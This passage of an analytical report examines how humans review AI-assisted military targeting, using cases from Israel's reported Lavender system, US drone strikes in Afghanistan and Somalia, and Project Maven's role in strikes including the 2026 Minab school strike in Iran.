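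With f at 10 percent, the male check catches a wrongly marked woman for every 33 minutes of reviewers' work, while the analyst with independent evidence takes 25 hours to catch each error. It makes sense to use the male check as a filter before the full review, but the male check alone leaves nine-tenths of the errors in place. If the military did the full review only for people it was about to bomb, 25 hours of work would spare a man who was not a fighter, and often his family too, and it is hard to argue that this is too much work.

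### Whether "statistically it's fine" is a defence

The officer who described treating mistakes statistically summed up the reasoning to Abraham as "statistically it's fine". Some outside observers thought the error rate was good. James Joyner, a professor of security studies and former US Army officer, wrote in Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine ‘Lavender’ To Target Hamas* that 90 percent accuracy was far higher than he would have guessed. He had a strong sense that American forces in Iraq, Afghanistan and Yemen had erred considerably more often, because their intelligence was spotty.

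He may be right about that, although he gives no figures. But the number of people wrongly marked depends on both the error rate and how many people a method marks. If human analysts pick 50 targets and get one in five wrong, they wrongly mark ten people. A program that picks 37,000 and gets one in ten wrong marks 3,700. The program is more accurate but puts far more civilians in danger, because picking another target takes almost no extra work. The comparison with human analysts also leaves out the option of having them properly check what the program finds.

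An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post makes a legal version of the defence, arguing that the law requires mistakes in war to be reasonable under the circumstances, not that they never happen. That is correct, and a "zero error" standard would make it impossible to fight. But whether a mistake is reasonable depends on what the attacker could have done to avoid it. An officer who had time to investigate a man but only listened to his voice has made a different kind of mistake from one who investigated and was deceived.

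In *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (The Guardian, 2024), the IDF says its procedures require an individual assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target, and that it does not make these assessments "categorically". The IDF and its critics therefore agree that each target must be assessed individually, but disagree about whether officers did this.

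In 2006, Barak, Rivlin and Beinisch of Israel's Supreme Court declined to ban the policy of killing suspected militants, but required individual judgment in each case. They held in *Public Committee Against Torture v. Government* that the military must examine each case beforehand, that an independent investigation must follow, and that the findings must rest on the merits of the specific case. The judgment, as quoted in JURIST's *Israel high court rules some targeted killings legal* (2006), requires information "which has been most thoroughly verified" about the person's identity and activity, and places a heavy burden of proof on the army. The policy before the court was much smaller, having killed almost 300 members of armed groups by the end of 2005, by the petitioners' count.

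A defender of Lavender could reply that all evidence is probabilistic. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* argues similarly about software that searches phone records, noting that an informant can also be wrong and that the law has no particular reason to treat the two sources differently. If an officer may act on an informant who is right nine times out of ten, it is not obvious why he may not act on a program that is right as often.

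This argument, the best for the defence, works only if the officer has no other information. Suppose the taxi driver is one of ten men on the list, and the other nine are fighters. Until somebody investigates, each of them has a nine in ten chance of being a fighter. After a few hours of work, an analyst may have cleared the driver and become more confident about the other nine. The average reflected what she did not know about the ten men, and she could have learned more before anyone fired. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* describes the same work in legal terms, saying that a reasonable decision requires a fair evaluation of the sources, the remaining uncertainties and the possible alternative explanations. The man's work as a taxi driver is one such explanation, and neither his score nor his voice would reveal it.

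The 10 percent also does not count the other people in the house. Two of the officers told Abraham that in the first weeks the military allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior target, though B. said the limit later fell to five for a time before rising again. Officers could justify the deaths of a target's family and neighbours only by the military advantage of killing a fighter, and there was no such advantage if the target was not one.

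## Age, sex and phone signals as tests in US drone strikes

American forces treated a man's age and sex as evidence against him years before anyone reported on Lavender. In Afghanistan, Pakistan and Somalia, drone crews watched people on video and intelligence staff tracked their phones. The two strikes with the fullest public record involved shortcuts similar to those in Gaza, but nobody has reported that software recommended the targets, so machine learning can't be the only cause of these shortcuts. One of the two strikes is also far better documented than anything from Gaza, because the US military transcribed what the drone crew said during the hours they watched their target.

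### The military-age male

A military-age male, or MAM in the crews' shorthand, is a man or older boy who looks old enough to fight. The term has no fixed age range. A soldier who directed aircraft in the 2010 Uruzgan strike told investigators that it could cover a boy of 13, according to *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, geographer Derek Gregory's reconstruction of the strike in Geographical Imaginations.

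In Afghanistan, the label covered an estimated 8.7 million men between 15 and 64, according to a 2013 investigation by the journalist Nick Turse, available from Type Investigations. Even if the Taliban had 50,000 fighters, all of them men in that age range, only one in 174 of those men would have been a fighter.

Reporting that a house holds four men and three women can still be useful, but it becomes a problem when soldiers treat the description as a conclusion. A US Army handbook on preventing civilian casualties, which Turse quotes, gives the label as an example of "leading language" because it implies that the men are "armed forces and therefore legitimate targets".

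In her 2018 doctoral thesis at McMaster University, the political scientist Sarah Shoker argues that "military-age male" never meant the same as "combatant", but that officials used the label to mark men and boys for different treatment, until they used a male body as shorthand for a combatant when assessing collateral damage. This helps explain how the practice could exist alongside rules that forbade it. Analysts looked hard for women and children, whose presence could stop a strike, but had no similar routine for finding male civilians, so the practice did not require an order to attack all men.

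The NATO-led force in Afghanistan denied that it worked this way. A spokesperson told Turse that its troops did not attack people for being of military age, only for showing hostile intent or committing a hostile act. The force also claimed it had never targeted and killed a military-age male who later turned out not to be an insurgent, which is hard to believe after the Uruzgan strike.

### Strikes on people without names

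In a signature strike, the attacker chooses people to target by their behaviour or surroundings, without knowing their names. The CIA used such strikes widely in Pakistan from 2008. Analysts watched a compound or a group of vehicles for patterns they associated with militants, such as armed men travelling together or people training at a suspected camp.

Soldiers in most wars don't know the names of the people they shoot at. That isn't a problem in itself, since a target's behaviour, such as firing a mortar, can show that he is fighting. In a 2013 article on the legality of signature strikes, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller judged signatures by what the behaviour proves. He accepted some, such as handling explosives, and rejected others, including being a military-age male in an area of known terrorist activity, which only adds a location to a single-attribute check.

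The United States has never published its list of signatures, so outsiders can't tell how often it relied on the weak ones. The New York Times reported in 2012 that some State Department officials thought the CIA's criteria were too lax, because men loading fertiliser onto a truck could be bomb-makers or farmers. An administration official told the newspaper that the White House assumed "guilt by association". Officials also counted dead men of military age as combatants unless later intelligence cleared them. Tommy Vietor, a spokesman for President Obama's National Security Council, would not tell Turse whether the president considered all such men legitimate targets, but said the government acted lawfully and took extraordinary care.

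### The convoy in Uruzgan

Shortly before five in the morning on 21 February 2010, the crew of an American gunship found three vehicles driving towards Khod, a village in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province. A US special forces team was there with Afghan troops, looking for a bomb factory, and had intercepted Taliban messages about gathering fighters for an attack. *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021) quotes the team's air controller, who directed the aircraft from the ground. When told of the vehicles, he replied that they were "bad" and that the Americans would have to work on "trying to get enough to engage".

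The only link between the vehicles and the messages was that both were in the area. Investigators later established that the voices were unrelated to the convoy. The speakers in the messages used Pashto, while the passengers spoke Dari.

The gunship's cameras could not make out any weapons, so a Predator drone took over. Its crew sat at an air force base in Nevada, while analysts known as screeners watched the same video in Florida and typed their observations into a chat. The drone's pilot radioed information to the air controller, who was with the captain in command on the ground. The captain would decide whether to strike, but he relied on this chain to know who was in the vehicles.

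At 05:36 a screener reported at least one child beside one of the vehicles, then two. The Predator crew did not want to believe it. The camera operator doubted that children would be out at that hour, then conceded that there might be a teenager. The pilot complained that the screeners were quick to report children but not rifles. When he passed the report on, he described the two children as "possible" children. He later explained that the crew used the word when they were unsure of a screener's call.

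The passengers got out to pray a little after six, and a screener noticed an adolescent. The camera operator remarked that teenagers can fight. A woman in the convoy later said that men and women had got out at this stop, but at 07:38 the pilot reported 21 military-age males, no females and two possible children. The controller asked whether "children" meant teenagers or toddlers. Without consulting the screeners, the camera operator suggested about 12, and the pilot told the controller "early teens". The screeners then agreed on "adolescents" and later reduced the number to one. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

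Holder points out that the words changed in those two minutes but the pictures did not. The people using those words also defined them differently. The Los Angeles Times' *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations* reports that the lead screener, a civilian contractor, told investigators she had switched from "children" to "adolescents" after deciding that they looked between 7 and 13. Her new term reached a controller who thought a 13-year-old could be a military-age male, though she may have been using it for a child of seven.

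Two helicopters arrived to carry out the attack at about 08:45. The Predator pilot told their crews to expect about 21 military-age males with about three rifles. He did not mention anyone younger in the briefing as Type Investigations quotes it. The helicopters destroyed all three vehicles and stopped firing when the crews noticed the bright clothing that Afghan women wear.

The convoy had been carrying more than 30 civilians. They were Hazaras, a minority that the Taliban had persecuted, and they were travelling to Kandahar together for safety. Village elders named 23 dead, while American investigators counted 15 or 16. Another 12 were injured. Troops who searched the wreckage found no weapons.

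Major General Timothy McHale of the US Army, who investigated the strike, concluded that the ground commander had lacked a clear understanding of who was in the vehicles, and that the Predator crew had led the team to believe they held only armed military-age males. According to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), the crew had ignored or played down information that the convoy was anything other than an attacking force. General Robert Otto of the Air Force, who also investigated, wrote that the crew's faulty communications had allowed adolescents to be "transformed into military aged males". However, the reported number of men stayed at 21, so the children, about whom the helicopter crews had no warning, seem to have been dropped from the description rather than added to the count.

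The generals disagreed about the crew's attitude. McHale accepted an officer's description of a "Top Gun" mentality, but Otto found no such mentality. McHale's most important finding, in a passage that Type Investigations quotes, was that everyone involved had treated any grown man, and any teenager old enough to fight, as a lawful target. His recommendation to stop using the term "military-age male" was one of several reforms that followed.

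### Three boxes to tick

The crew rarely mentioned the law of war. According to Geographical Imaginations, the camera operator once remarked that assessing "proportionality and distinction", two of that law's principles, was the ground commander's job, and the pilot replied that he was not so worried about this from the crew's standpoint. Holder, writing for Article 36, a British group that campaigns for limits on weapons, explains that the crew were following their rules of engagement. These allowed a strike in self-defence against people showing "hostile intent", meaning a threat of imminent force, and under the US definition "imminent" did not have to mean immediate.

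To establish hostile intent, the crew and the controller looked for weapons, military-age males with no women or children among them, and "tactical" movement. Holder argues that they had taken the passengers for insurgents from the start and spent the next hours collecting what they needed to make a strike permissible. In his view, they never tested whether the passengers were insurgents, though he doesn't claim that they knowingly targeted civilians.

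When the crew could see no weapons, the pilot suggested that the men were hiding them under their clothes, so the passengers were suspect whether or not a rifle was visible. The crew also spoke of being unable to "PID weapons". PID stands for positive identification, a standard for judging a target, but the crew used it only to mean being sure that an object was a gun, a misuse that McHale criticised. A gun would have proved little, because rifles were common among Afghan civilians, and Afghan forces allied with the Americans sometimes carried theirs out of uniform.

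The crew handled the vehicles' movements in much the same way. The convoy first drove towards the American team, which looked like the start of an attack. When it turned west, the crew attributed this to the road. As it drove further away, they and the controller considered whether it was "flanking" (circling round to attack from another side). The lead screener wrote that it was too far from the troops for that and seemed to be leaving the area, but the pilot never passed her assessment on. The vehicles were five or six kilometres from the team when the gunship found them and, by most measurements, 12 to 15 kilometres away when the helicopters struck. An investigator asked the controller whether the convoy could have done anything to prevent the strike, and he answered that it could have "travelled north".

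If the crew will read both driving towards the troops and driving away from them as signs of an attack, the direction is no longer evidence of one. In Gaza, hearing a man's voice did at least establish that the speaker was male. The Uruzgan crew used weak proxies and also misread them. The passengers were unarmed, included women and children, and were moving away from the troops.

Holder writes that no one in the transcript raised the possibility that the passengers were not insurgents. That seems right for the crew and the controller, but others had doubts. Soon after eight, Captain Brad Cowan, a military lawyer in Kandahar, watched the same video and saw no hostile act or intent. He thought anyone recognisable as a child in such poor footage must be quite young. He recommended a show of force instead of an attack, and officers there agreed to send helicopters to stop the vehicles so troops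 could search them and question the passengers.

That search would have produced independent evidence about who the passengers were. But the captain on the ground didn't know about the plan and ordered the strike before the search took place. He said he had told Kandahar what he was about to do. The investigators could not confirm this because the transcripts they had of his reports ended at 06:50.

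Holder acknowledges that this is a single case with no comparable data, so he cannot show that other crews behave the same way. He gives two reasons to suspect that they might. First, researchers have seen people in courts, police patrols and offices treat rules as something to satisfy on the way to a decision they have already made. Second, the military's investigators treated most of the crew's reasoning as normal. The second reason is stronger, though McHale criticized both the crew's use of "positive identification" and the assumption about adult men, which shows that the investigators were less indifferent than Holder suggests. The public has this transcript because the strike went terribly wrong, so we can't tell from it how often crews reason like this and turn out to be right.

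### The fifth adult male

Eight years later, a US task force in Somalia made a simpler mistake. On 1 April 2018, it was watching a pickup truck that it linked to al-Shabab, an Islamist armed group, near the town of El Buur. Analysts logged each person who got in as an adult male, or "ADM". They agreed on the passengers' sex and age but disagreed on how many there were, and they did not tell the commander about this disagreement. The commander approved the strike on the understanding that no women or children would be hurt.

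One of the people counted as adult males was Luul Dahir Mohamed, a 22-year-old woman carrying her four-year-old daughter, Mariam Shilow Muse. Both survived the first missile. The Americans saw what they took to be one survivor running from the truck and fired again, killing both. The Intercept, which obtained the military's investigation through a freedom of information request, identified the victims in a story that the Pulitzer Center (2023) republished.

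US Africa Command announced the next day that it had killed five terrorists and no civilians. PBS's *U.S. military admits civilian deaths in Somalia airstrike* (2019) reports that the command took a year to admit publicly that a woman and a child had died. The task force's appointed investigator had already reached that conclusion in June 2018. Analysts had reviewed the video several times without noticing the mistake, until more experienced colleagues went through it. The investigator said the biggest factor was the pressure the original team had felt to produce a count quickly. He also found that some members had no experience of analysing drone video, but he concluded that the strike had complied with the rules of engagement.

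The Lavender calculations in the previous section assumed that reviewers can always tell a man from a woman. This is probably easier to do from a voice on the phone than from a figure seen from the air, but El Buur shows that hurried people can get a person's sex wrong.

The investigation also did little to examine whether the men were civilians. It classed four dead men as al-Shabab operatives. Somali sources told The Intercept that the passengers included the head of the group's local police and a tax collector, but also a 20-year-old student going home for the school holidays. If they are right about the student, the investigation corrected the sex of one passenger but missed a male civilian. The tax collector may also have been a civilian under the ICRC's guidance, as an armed group's cook would be.

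The rules gave men less protection from the start. Donald Bolduc, a former commander of US special operations forces in Africa, said the military considered any military-age male a legitimate target if it saw him with suspected al-Shabab members in the group's territory. A later review by the Biden administration reportedly found that in some countries the rules had required "near certainty" that no women or children would die, but had set a lower standard for civilian men. Africa Command did not answer The Intercept's questions. Its commander in 2019, General Thomas Waldhauser, said the command held itself to exacting standards and acknowledged when it fell short.

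### Finding the phone

Video shows a person, however badly, but a phone's location shows only where a device is. The network identifies the SIM card, the small chip that carries a subscriber's identity, and sometimes the handset. A drone can carry equipment that imitates a phone mast, so that nearby phones connect to it and operators can locate them. If the SIM card on the target list connects, the operators have confirmed that the card is there, but not who is holding it.

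Jeremy Scahill and Glenn Greenwald reported in The Intercept in 2014 that US forces had sometimes launched drone strikes after locating a target's phone, without confirming who had it. Their main source was a former drone operator for the Joint Special Operations Command who had also worked with the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service. He said that the military or the CIA often struck on the basis of a phone's activity and location, without using agents or informants on the ground to confirm the target's identity. He said they were "not going after people" but after their phones.

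He said that some targets knew about the tracking and had as many as 16 SIM cards. Taliban leaders would put everyone's cards in a bag at a meeting, mix them up and hand them out again. Other targets didn't know about the tracking and lent their phones to friends or relatives. A decade later, an Israeli officer blamed the same kind of phone lending for most of Lavender's mistakes. The operator was sure that the method had also killed many of the right people, but he gave no error rate.

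The White House replied that it based its assessments on a variety of sources rather than a single piece of information, but it would not say whether it had ever approved a strike without human intelligence. An assessment can use several pieces of information without including any human intelligence. A phone's call records, its location and an intercepted conversation are three pieces of information, and all three can mislead if the phone has changed hands.

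The NSA had also tried using machine learning to choose phones. In 2015 The Intercept published slides from 2012 about a program called SKYNET, which analysed the phone records of 55 million people in Pakistan to find couriers for al-Qaeda. It scored people by how closely their travel, their calls and their swapping of SIM cards or handsets resembled those of known couriers. Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, got a high score, and a slide labelled him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. He interviewed militants for his job, so he would have travelled to some of the same places as a courier and called some of the same people.

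The slides give error rates, which nobody has published for Lavender. When the NSA set the threshold so that the program found half of the couriers, the program wrongly flagged 0.18 percent of other people, or 99,000 out of 55 million. An improved version lowered the rate to 0.008 percent, or 4,400 people, who would probably still have outnumbered the real couriers. Ars Technica pointed out in 2016 that the NSA had only seven known couriers to train and test the program on, which is far too few to trust either figure.

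The SKYNET slides describe a search for couriers, whom an intelligence agency may well prefer to follow rather than kill, and no public evidence connects a SKYNET score to a particular strike. The slides therefore do not support the suggestion in Ars Technica's headline that the program might be killing thousands of innocent people. But more than ten years before Lavender became public, the NSA was already scoring people in a large population on how closely they resembled a handful of suspects.

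### People aboard the boats

Since 2 September 2025, US forces have been attacking boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that the Trump administration says are smuggling drugs. The attacks were continuing when this report was written. *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (Ceder, 2026) reported six deaths on 30 November 2026. No public evidence suggests that software recommended the boats as targets, but the campaign is a useful comparison because members of Congress have described what officials told them about identifying the people on board.

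After the first attack, President Trump wrote that the military had struck "positively identified" members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, according to a CNN report carried by the broadcaster KION. Senators who wrote to the administration said it had provided no evidence for its claims.

Pentagon officials gave a different account in a classified briefing on 30 October 2025. Sara Jacobs, a Democratic member of the House Armed Services Committee who attended, said in The Intercept's *Trump Administration Admits It Doesn’t Know Who Exactly It’s Killing* (2025) that the officials did not know the identities of everyone they had killed. She said they did not think they needed to "positively identify individuals on the vessels", only to show a connection to a designated terrorist organisation or one of its affiliates. By December, seven government officials had told The Intercept (2025)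 that the military had admitted in such briefings that it did not know exactly whom it was killing.

The Pentagon's press secretary did not reply to questions about this, so the public has accounts from a political opponent and several anonymous officials, but no transcript. The military may have known something about a man without knowing his name, for example from an informant's report or an intercepted call about a boat, and some officials guessed that it did not want to reveal such sources. But a link between a boat and a gang doesn't establish the status of each passenger. The crew in Uruzgan had misused the standard of positive identification, while the officials in this case, if Jacobs reported the briefing accurately, did not think the standard applied to individuals at all.

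She also said the officials could not hold or try the survivors of one attack because they lacked the evidence. A criminal court requires more proof than the law of war does, so this lack of evidence is less damning than it sounds. But the difference helps the administration only if the United States is in an armed conflict with the gangs, as the administration asserts. Many legal experts deny this, and if they are right, the passengers were civilians even if they were smuggling drugs.

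A senior officer on the Pentagon's Joint Staff said in a classified briefing that some of the people killed in the attack on the first boat, on 2 September, may have been victims of human trafficking, according to Turse (2026), in *Total Whitewash*. The president had said that the people on that boat were positively identified. By August 2026 the campaign had killed more than 220 people, over 120 of them in 2025. Two government officials told Turse that the Pentagon had concluded in its unpublished annual report to Congress that none of those killed in 2025 were civilians.

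## What is known of human review in strikes supported by Maven

No public evidence shows that software recommended the targets in the American strikes described so far, but in the 2026 war against Iran, almost every American strike reportedly had support from Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting programme. Much less is known about how people review Maven's output than about the check in Gaza that a target was male. The evidence shows that targeting became faster, but not that reviewers confirmed only one attribute.

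### Boxes on drone video

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel and intelligence officer, ran it day to day. The journalist Katrina Manson spoke to him every Friday for a year for her book on the programme. She describes Maven's early results in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026).

Maven began with computer vision, software that finds and labels objects in images. It examined each frame of a drone video separately and marked what it recognised on the operator's screen. The marks flickered because the software might recognise a vehicle in one frame and miss it in the next. The first version also marked everything it could find. Analysts in Somalia, where the military first tried it in live operations, found the marks distracting and soon stopped using the software.

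The Maven team then sent someone to work alongside the analysts and adjust the software. One decision was whether to mark a person with a box or a blob, since a blob could hide a weapon on his shoulder. The software eventually spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had noticed, which won over some of the sceptics. Manson says the software remained "extremely shonky" for years afterwards. According to her book, the first models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 percent.

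An analyst can correct many of the software's labeling mistakes by looking at the video, such as when it labels a rock as a person. But this check confirms only whether the label "person" or "vehicle" is correct, not whether anyone is a fighter.

### A display that proposes targets

The second part of the programme is the Maven Smart System, which combines data from satellites, drones, radar and intelligence reports on one screen. The software company Palantir built it after Google left the project in 2018 following protests by its workers. In March 2026 the Pentagon made it a "program of record", which is meant to secure its funding and spread its use across the military. The system used Claude, Anthropic's language model. Brian Hudson writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article for Foreign Policy in Focus, that Maven and Claude together suggested coordinates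 and ranked targets in Iran.

An analyst watching a video can compare the box with the object inside it, but an officer reviewing a recommended building sees coordinates, a priority and whatever intelligence the system has attached. To judge whether the recommendation is right, the officer has to know where that intelligence came from and how old it is. Manson says that much of Cukor's effort went into bypassing the intelligence side of the military and delivering AI straight to the people who run operations. That saves time, but intelligence analysts are the people most likely to notice that a source is out of date.

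A source familiar with the Pentagon's use of Claude told The Independent in March 2026 that the model helps staff get through intelligence reports faster, and that a human, not the model, decides what to strike. It is much less clear what that person has to confirm before approving a target, and how long they have to do it.

### The vehicle at Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. While most American surveillance was watching the compound, Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Maven's role became public only in 2026, through Manson's book. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) connects it to what a survivor had told the American broadcaster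 NPR.

The survivor, a father of five named Barakat, said he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press when helicopters hit them. The attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

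The software correctly detected a vehicle, but that detection could not settle the dispute over who was in it. Maven might have saved American lives if the men were fighters on their way to the compound. Barakat says they were farm workers, in which case they would probably have got home safely if the software had missed them too.

Shabibi does not say what, if anything, the commander checked between the detection and the attack. The commander may have had very little time, because troops were so close by. At Barisha, software gave a commander one more thing to judge in the middle of a raid, but the account is not evidence that he checked only one attribute.

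### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi also tried to measure Maven's effect across a whole campaign. He worked with Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, which also published the analysis as *Maven's dawn* (2026). According to Manson, Maven reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by US special forces, in December 2017. Shabibi compared the strikes that Airwars attributes to the United States in the two years before that month with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures, from which the deaths per strike are calculated.

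| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The minimum number of civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the increase in strikes accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The rest reflects more deaths per strike, but a difference of this size could easily be chance, because one strike in seven is only about nine strikes in the earlier period.

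Shabibi also acknowledges a more serious problem. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), this removed a rule that had required near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill civilians. The White House would not confirm or deny it. The Nation adds that US forces could now attack anyone they deemed a member of al-Shabab, who no longer had to pose a threat, and that fewer agencies had to vet each attack. Approval also moved down the chain of command. General Waldhauser of Africa Command had asked for the looser rules. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes and more civilian deaths without any software.

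The dates partly separate the two causes. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) includes strikes on 16 October and 12 November 2017 among its cases of civilian casualties. Both came after the rules changed and before Maven reportedly arrived. This suggests that the increase in harm had other causes and may have begun without Maven, though it does not rule out a role for Maven in later deaths. The "before" period also includes about nine months under the looser rules, so the comparison does not cleanly measure their effect either.

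The "after" period also does not show what happens when analysts rely on Maven, because they had switched the first version off. A much better test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, under the same rules and in the same months. The Pentagon could do this, but it rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi concludes only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reading, and the figures do not show that Maven increased harm either.

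The best testimony on what Americans checked before strikes in Somalia comes from a man who worked on strikes there and in Afghanistan, and he did not mention software. The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter* reports that he said a team had to pass a series of "wickets" before it could attack. These included the absence of civilians and seeing the target with a "known bad guy". There were normally five in Afghanistan but fewer in Somalia, and he never worked out which ones were decisive. He said there was almost no quality control. Being seen with a suspect is weak evidence against someone, since taxi drivers and relatives would meet that test too. But he described the military applying several criteria loosely, rather than reducing its review to one.

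In 2019 Africa Command claimed that more than 100 strikes since 2017 had killed no civilians, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*. Nine months earlier, the command's own investigator had concluded that the El Buur strike killed a woman and her child. Asked about the new analysis, Palantir said its technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war" but did not address the Somali figures.

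Outsiders will find it harder to repeat this kind of study for the current campaign, because Africa Command stopped publishing its casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025. The United States carried out at least 104 airstrikes in Somalia between January and the end of November 2026, according to the official count (DeCamp, 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*).

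### What the pace in Iran shows

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Hudson, citing Reuters, writes that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes. "Supported" could mean that Maven proposed a target, or only that it displayed intelligence on one that staff had chosen years earlier, so the figure is not a count of targets that AI recommended.

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that AI tools had cut some tasks from hours or days to as little as seconds. It also said it had hit a thousand targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. That average does not measure how long a reviewer spent on each target, because many people were working at once and some of the targets had been in American databases for years. Manson cautions that AI may not be the reason for the pace.

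Faster software does not have to make review worse. If it finds a building's file in seconds instead of hours, an analyst could use the time saved to look for reasons to doubt the file, though commanders can also use it to attack more targets. The figures from the first day suggest that speed was a priority, but they do not measure how much checking took place, so they cannot be compared with the 20 seconds that B., the Israeli officer, described to Abraham.

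### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajara Tayyiba elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) has identified at least 157 people who died, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Weapons experts identified fragments at the site as parts of a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Revolutionary Guards, part of Iran's armed forces. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) describes a satellite analysis by Amnesty International, which found that the school had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016.

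The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of what is known about the cause comes from officials who spoke anonymously to journalists. They have described three kinds of failure.

The best-supported explanation is an outdated record. In March, people briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times that officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from old data provided by the Defense Intelligence Agency. A person briefed on the preliminary assessment gave CBS News a similar account. By these accounts, the missile hit the building the officers had targeted, which had stopped being part of a military base about ten years earlier.

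Bloomberg's later reporting helps explain why nobody had corrected the record. In 2019, seven years before the strike, an analyst noticed that the site was a school. He entered a remark in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database, and his superiors missed it, so his finding did not reach the people who chose the target. These details come from *Probe Reveals Reason for US Bombing of Iranian Girls School* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's article by the Russian state broadcaster RT. RT has an interest in embarrassing the Pentagon, but the opening of the original article, as quoted in *Analyst's Missed Remark Surfaced in Iran School Strike Probe* (2026), also mentions the missed remarks and the unconnected systems.

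In September, Bloomberg reported that investigators had found four factors that contributed to the strike on a school in Minab, Iran: flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises these findings, but its headline overstates them. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) says Bloomberg also reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, but notes that AI's role remains unresolved. David Petraeus, a retired general with no official part in the inquiry, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

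These explanations are compatible. If the official database still listed the building as part of a naval base, any software that used the database would probably recommend it. A reviewer who looked the building up in the same database would not have found the mistake, but there was plenty of independent evidence. Reuters found a local business listing for the school and a website that had been online for years, with dozens of photographs of the children. Satellite images from the months before the strike showed playground markings. The Pentagon declined to comment on any of this, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

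The outdated record appears to be the root cause of the mistake, and people were responsible for leaving it uncorrected. AI may have contributed by proposing the site or by making staff less likely to question it. It is unclear whether the strike would have happened without Maven, since officers working by hand from the same database could have chosen the same building. The findings point to too little verification, but they do not show that a reviewer approved the strike after confirming only one attribute, such as the building's location.

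The United States has still not officially accepted responsibility for the Minab school strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the strike "correlated with a US strike", and described the site as a school "that is an active IRGC base" (the IRGC is Iran's Revolutionary Guards). President Trump said in June that he had seen nothing to make him believe the missile was American. But a US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its investigation (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By October, advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told staff that the report would not be released until after the November elections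 at the earliest, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

### Whether approval amounts to control

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled military decisions under human control. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics were concerned targeting could outpace people's ability to check it. Hudson had argued in more detail that July that a person who sees only a final recommendation, cannot inspect the data behind it and has seconds to decide is not exercising independent judgment. He added that software can shape a decision earlier, by determining which places rise to the top of a list and which facts never appear.

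The Independent's source and Petraeus may well be right that humans make the final decision, but this does not address what the witnesses said. An officer who is free to refuse a target has little reason to do so if the only file he sees describes a school as a naval base.

Central Command has responded to the Minab strike by tightening its targeting procedures and using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Investigators partly blamed the strike on overreliance on AI, but using more of it for verification could still work. Software could compare thousands of old database entries with recent satellite images, search for schools and clinics at the same coordinates, and show analysts forgotten remarks like the one from 2019. It would be little use if it only checked one military database against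 another that repeated the same error.

Lawmakers and diplomats have mostly written rules for weapons that act alone, which leaves out systems like Maven. In November 2026, countries at a United Nations conference were deciding whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of Shabibi's article, the treaty would not cover Maven, because the UN defines an autonomous weapon as a single system that both selects a target and strikes it. But a defence bill in the US House of Representatives would direct the Pentagon to extend its AI policy to software that supports target development or recommends attacks.

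## Why reviewers accept a machine's answer and check what is easy

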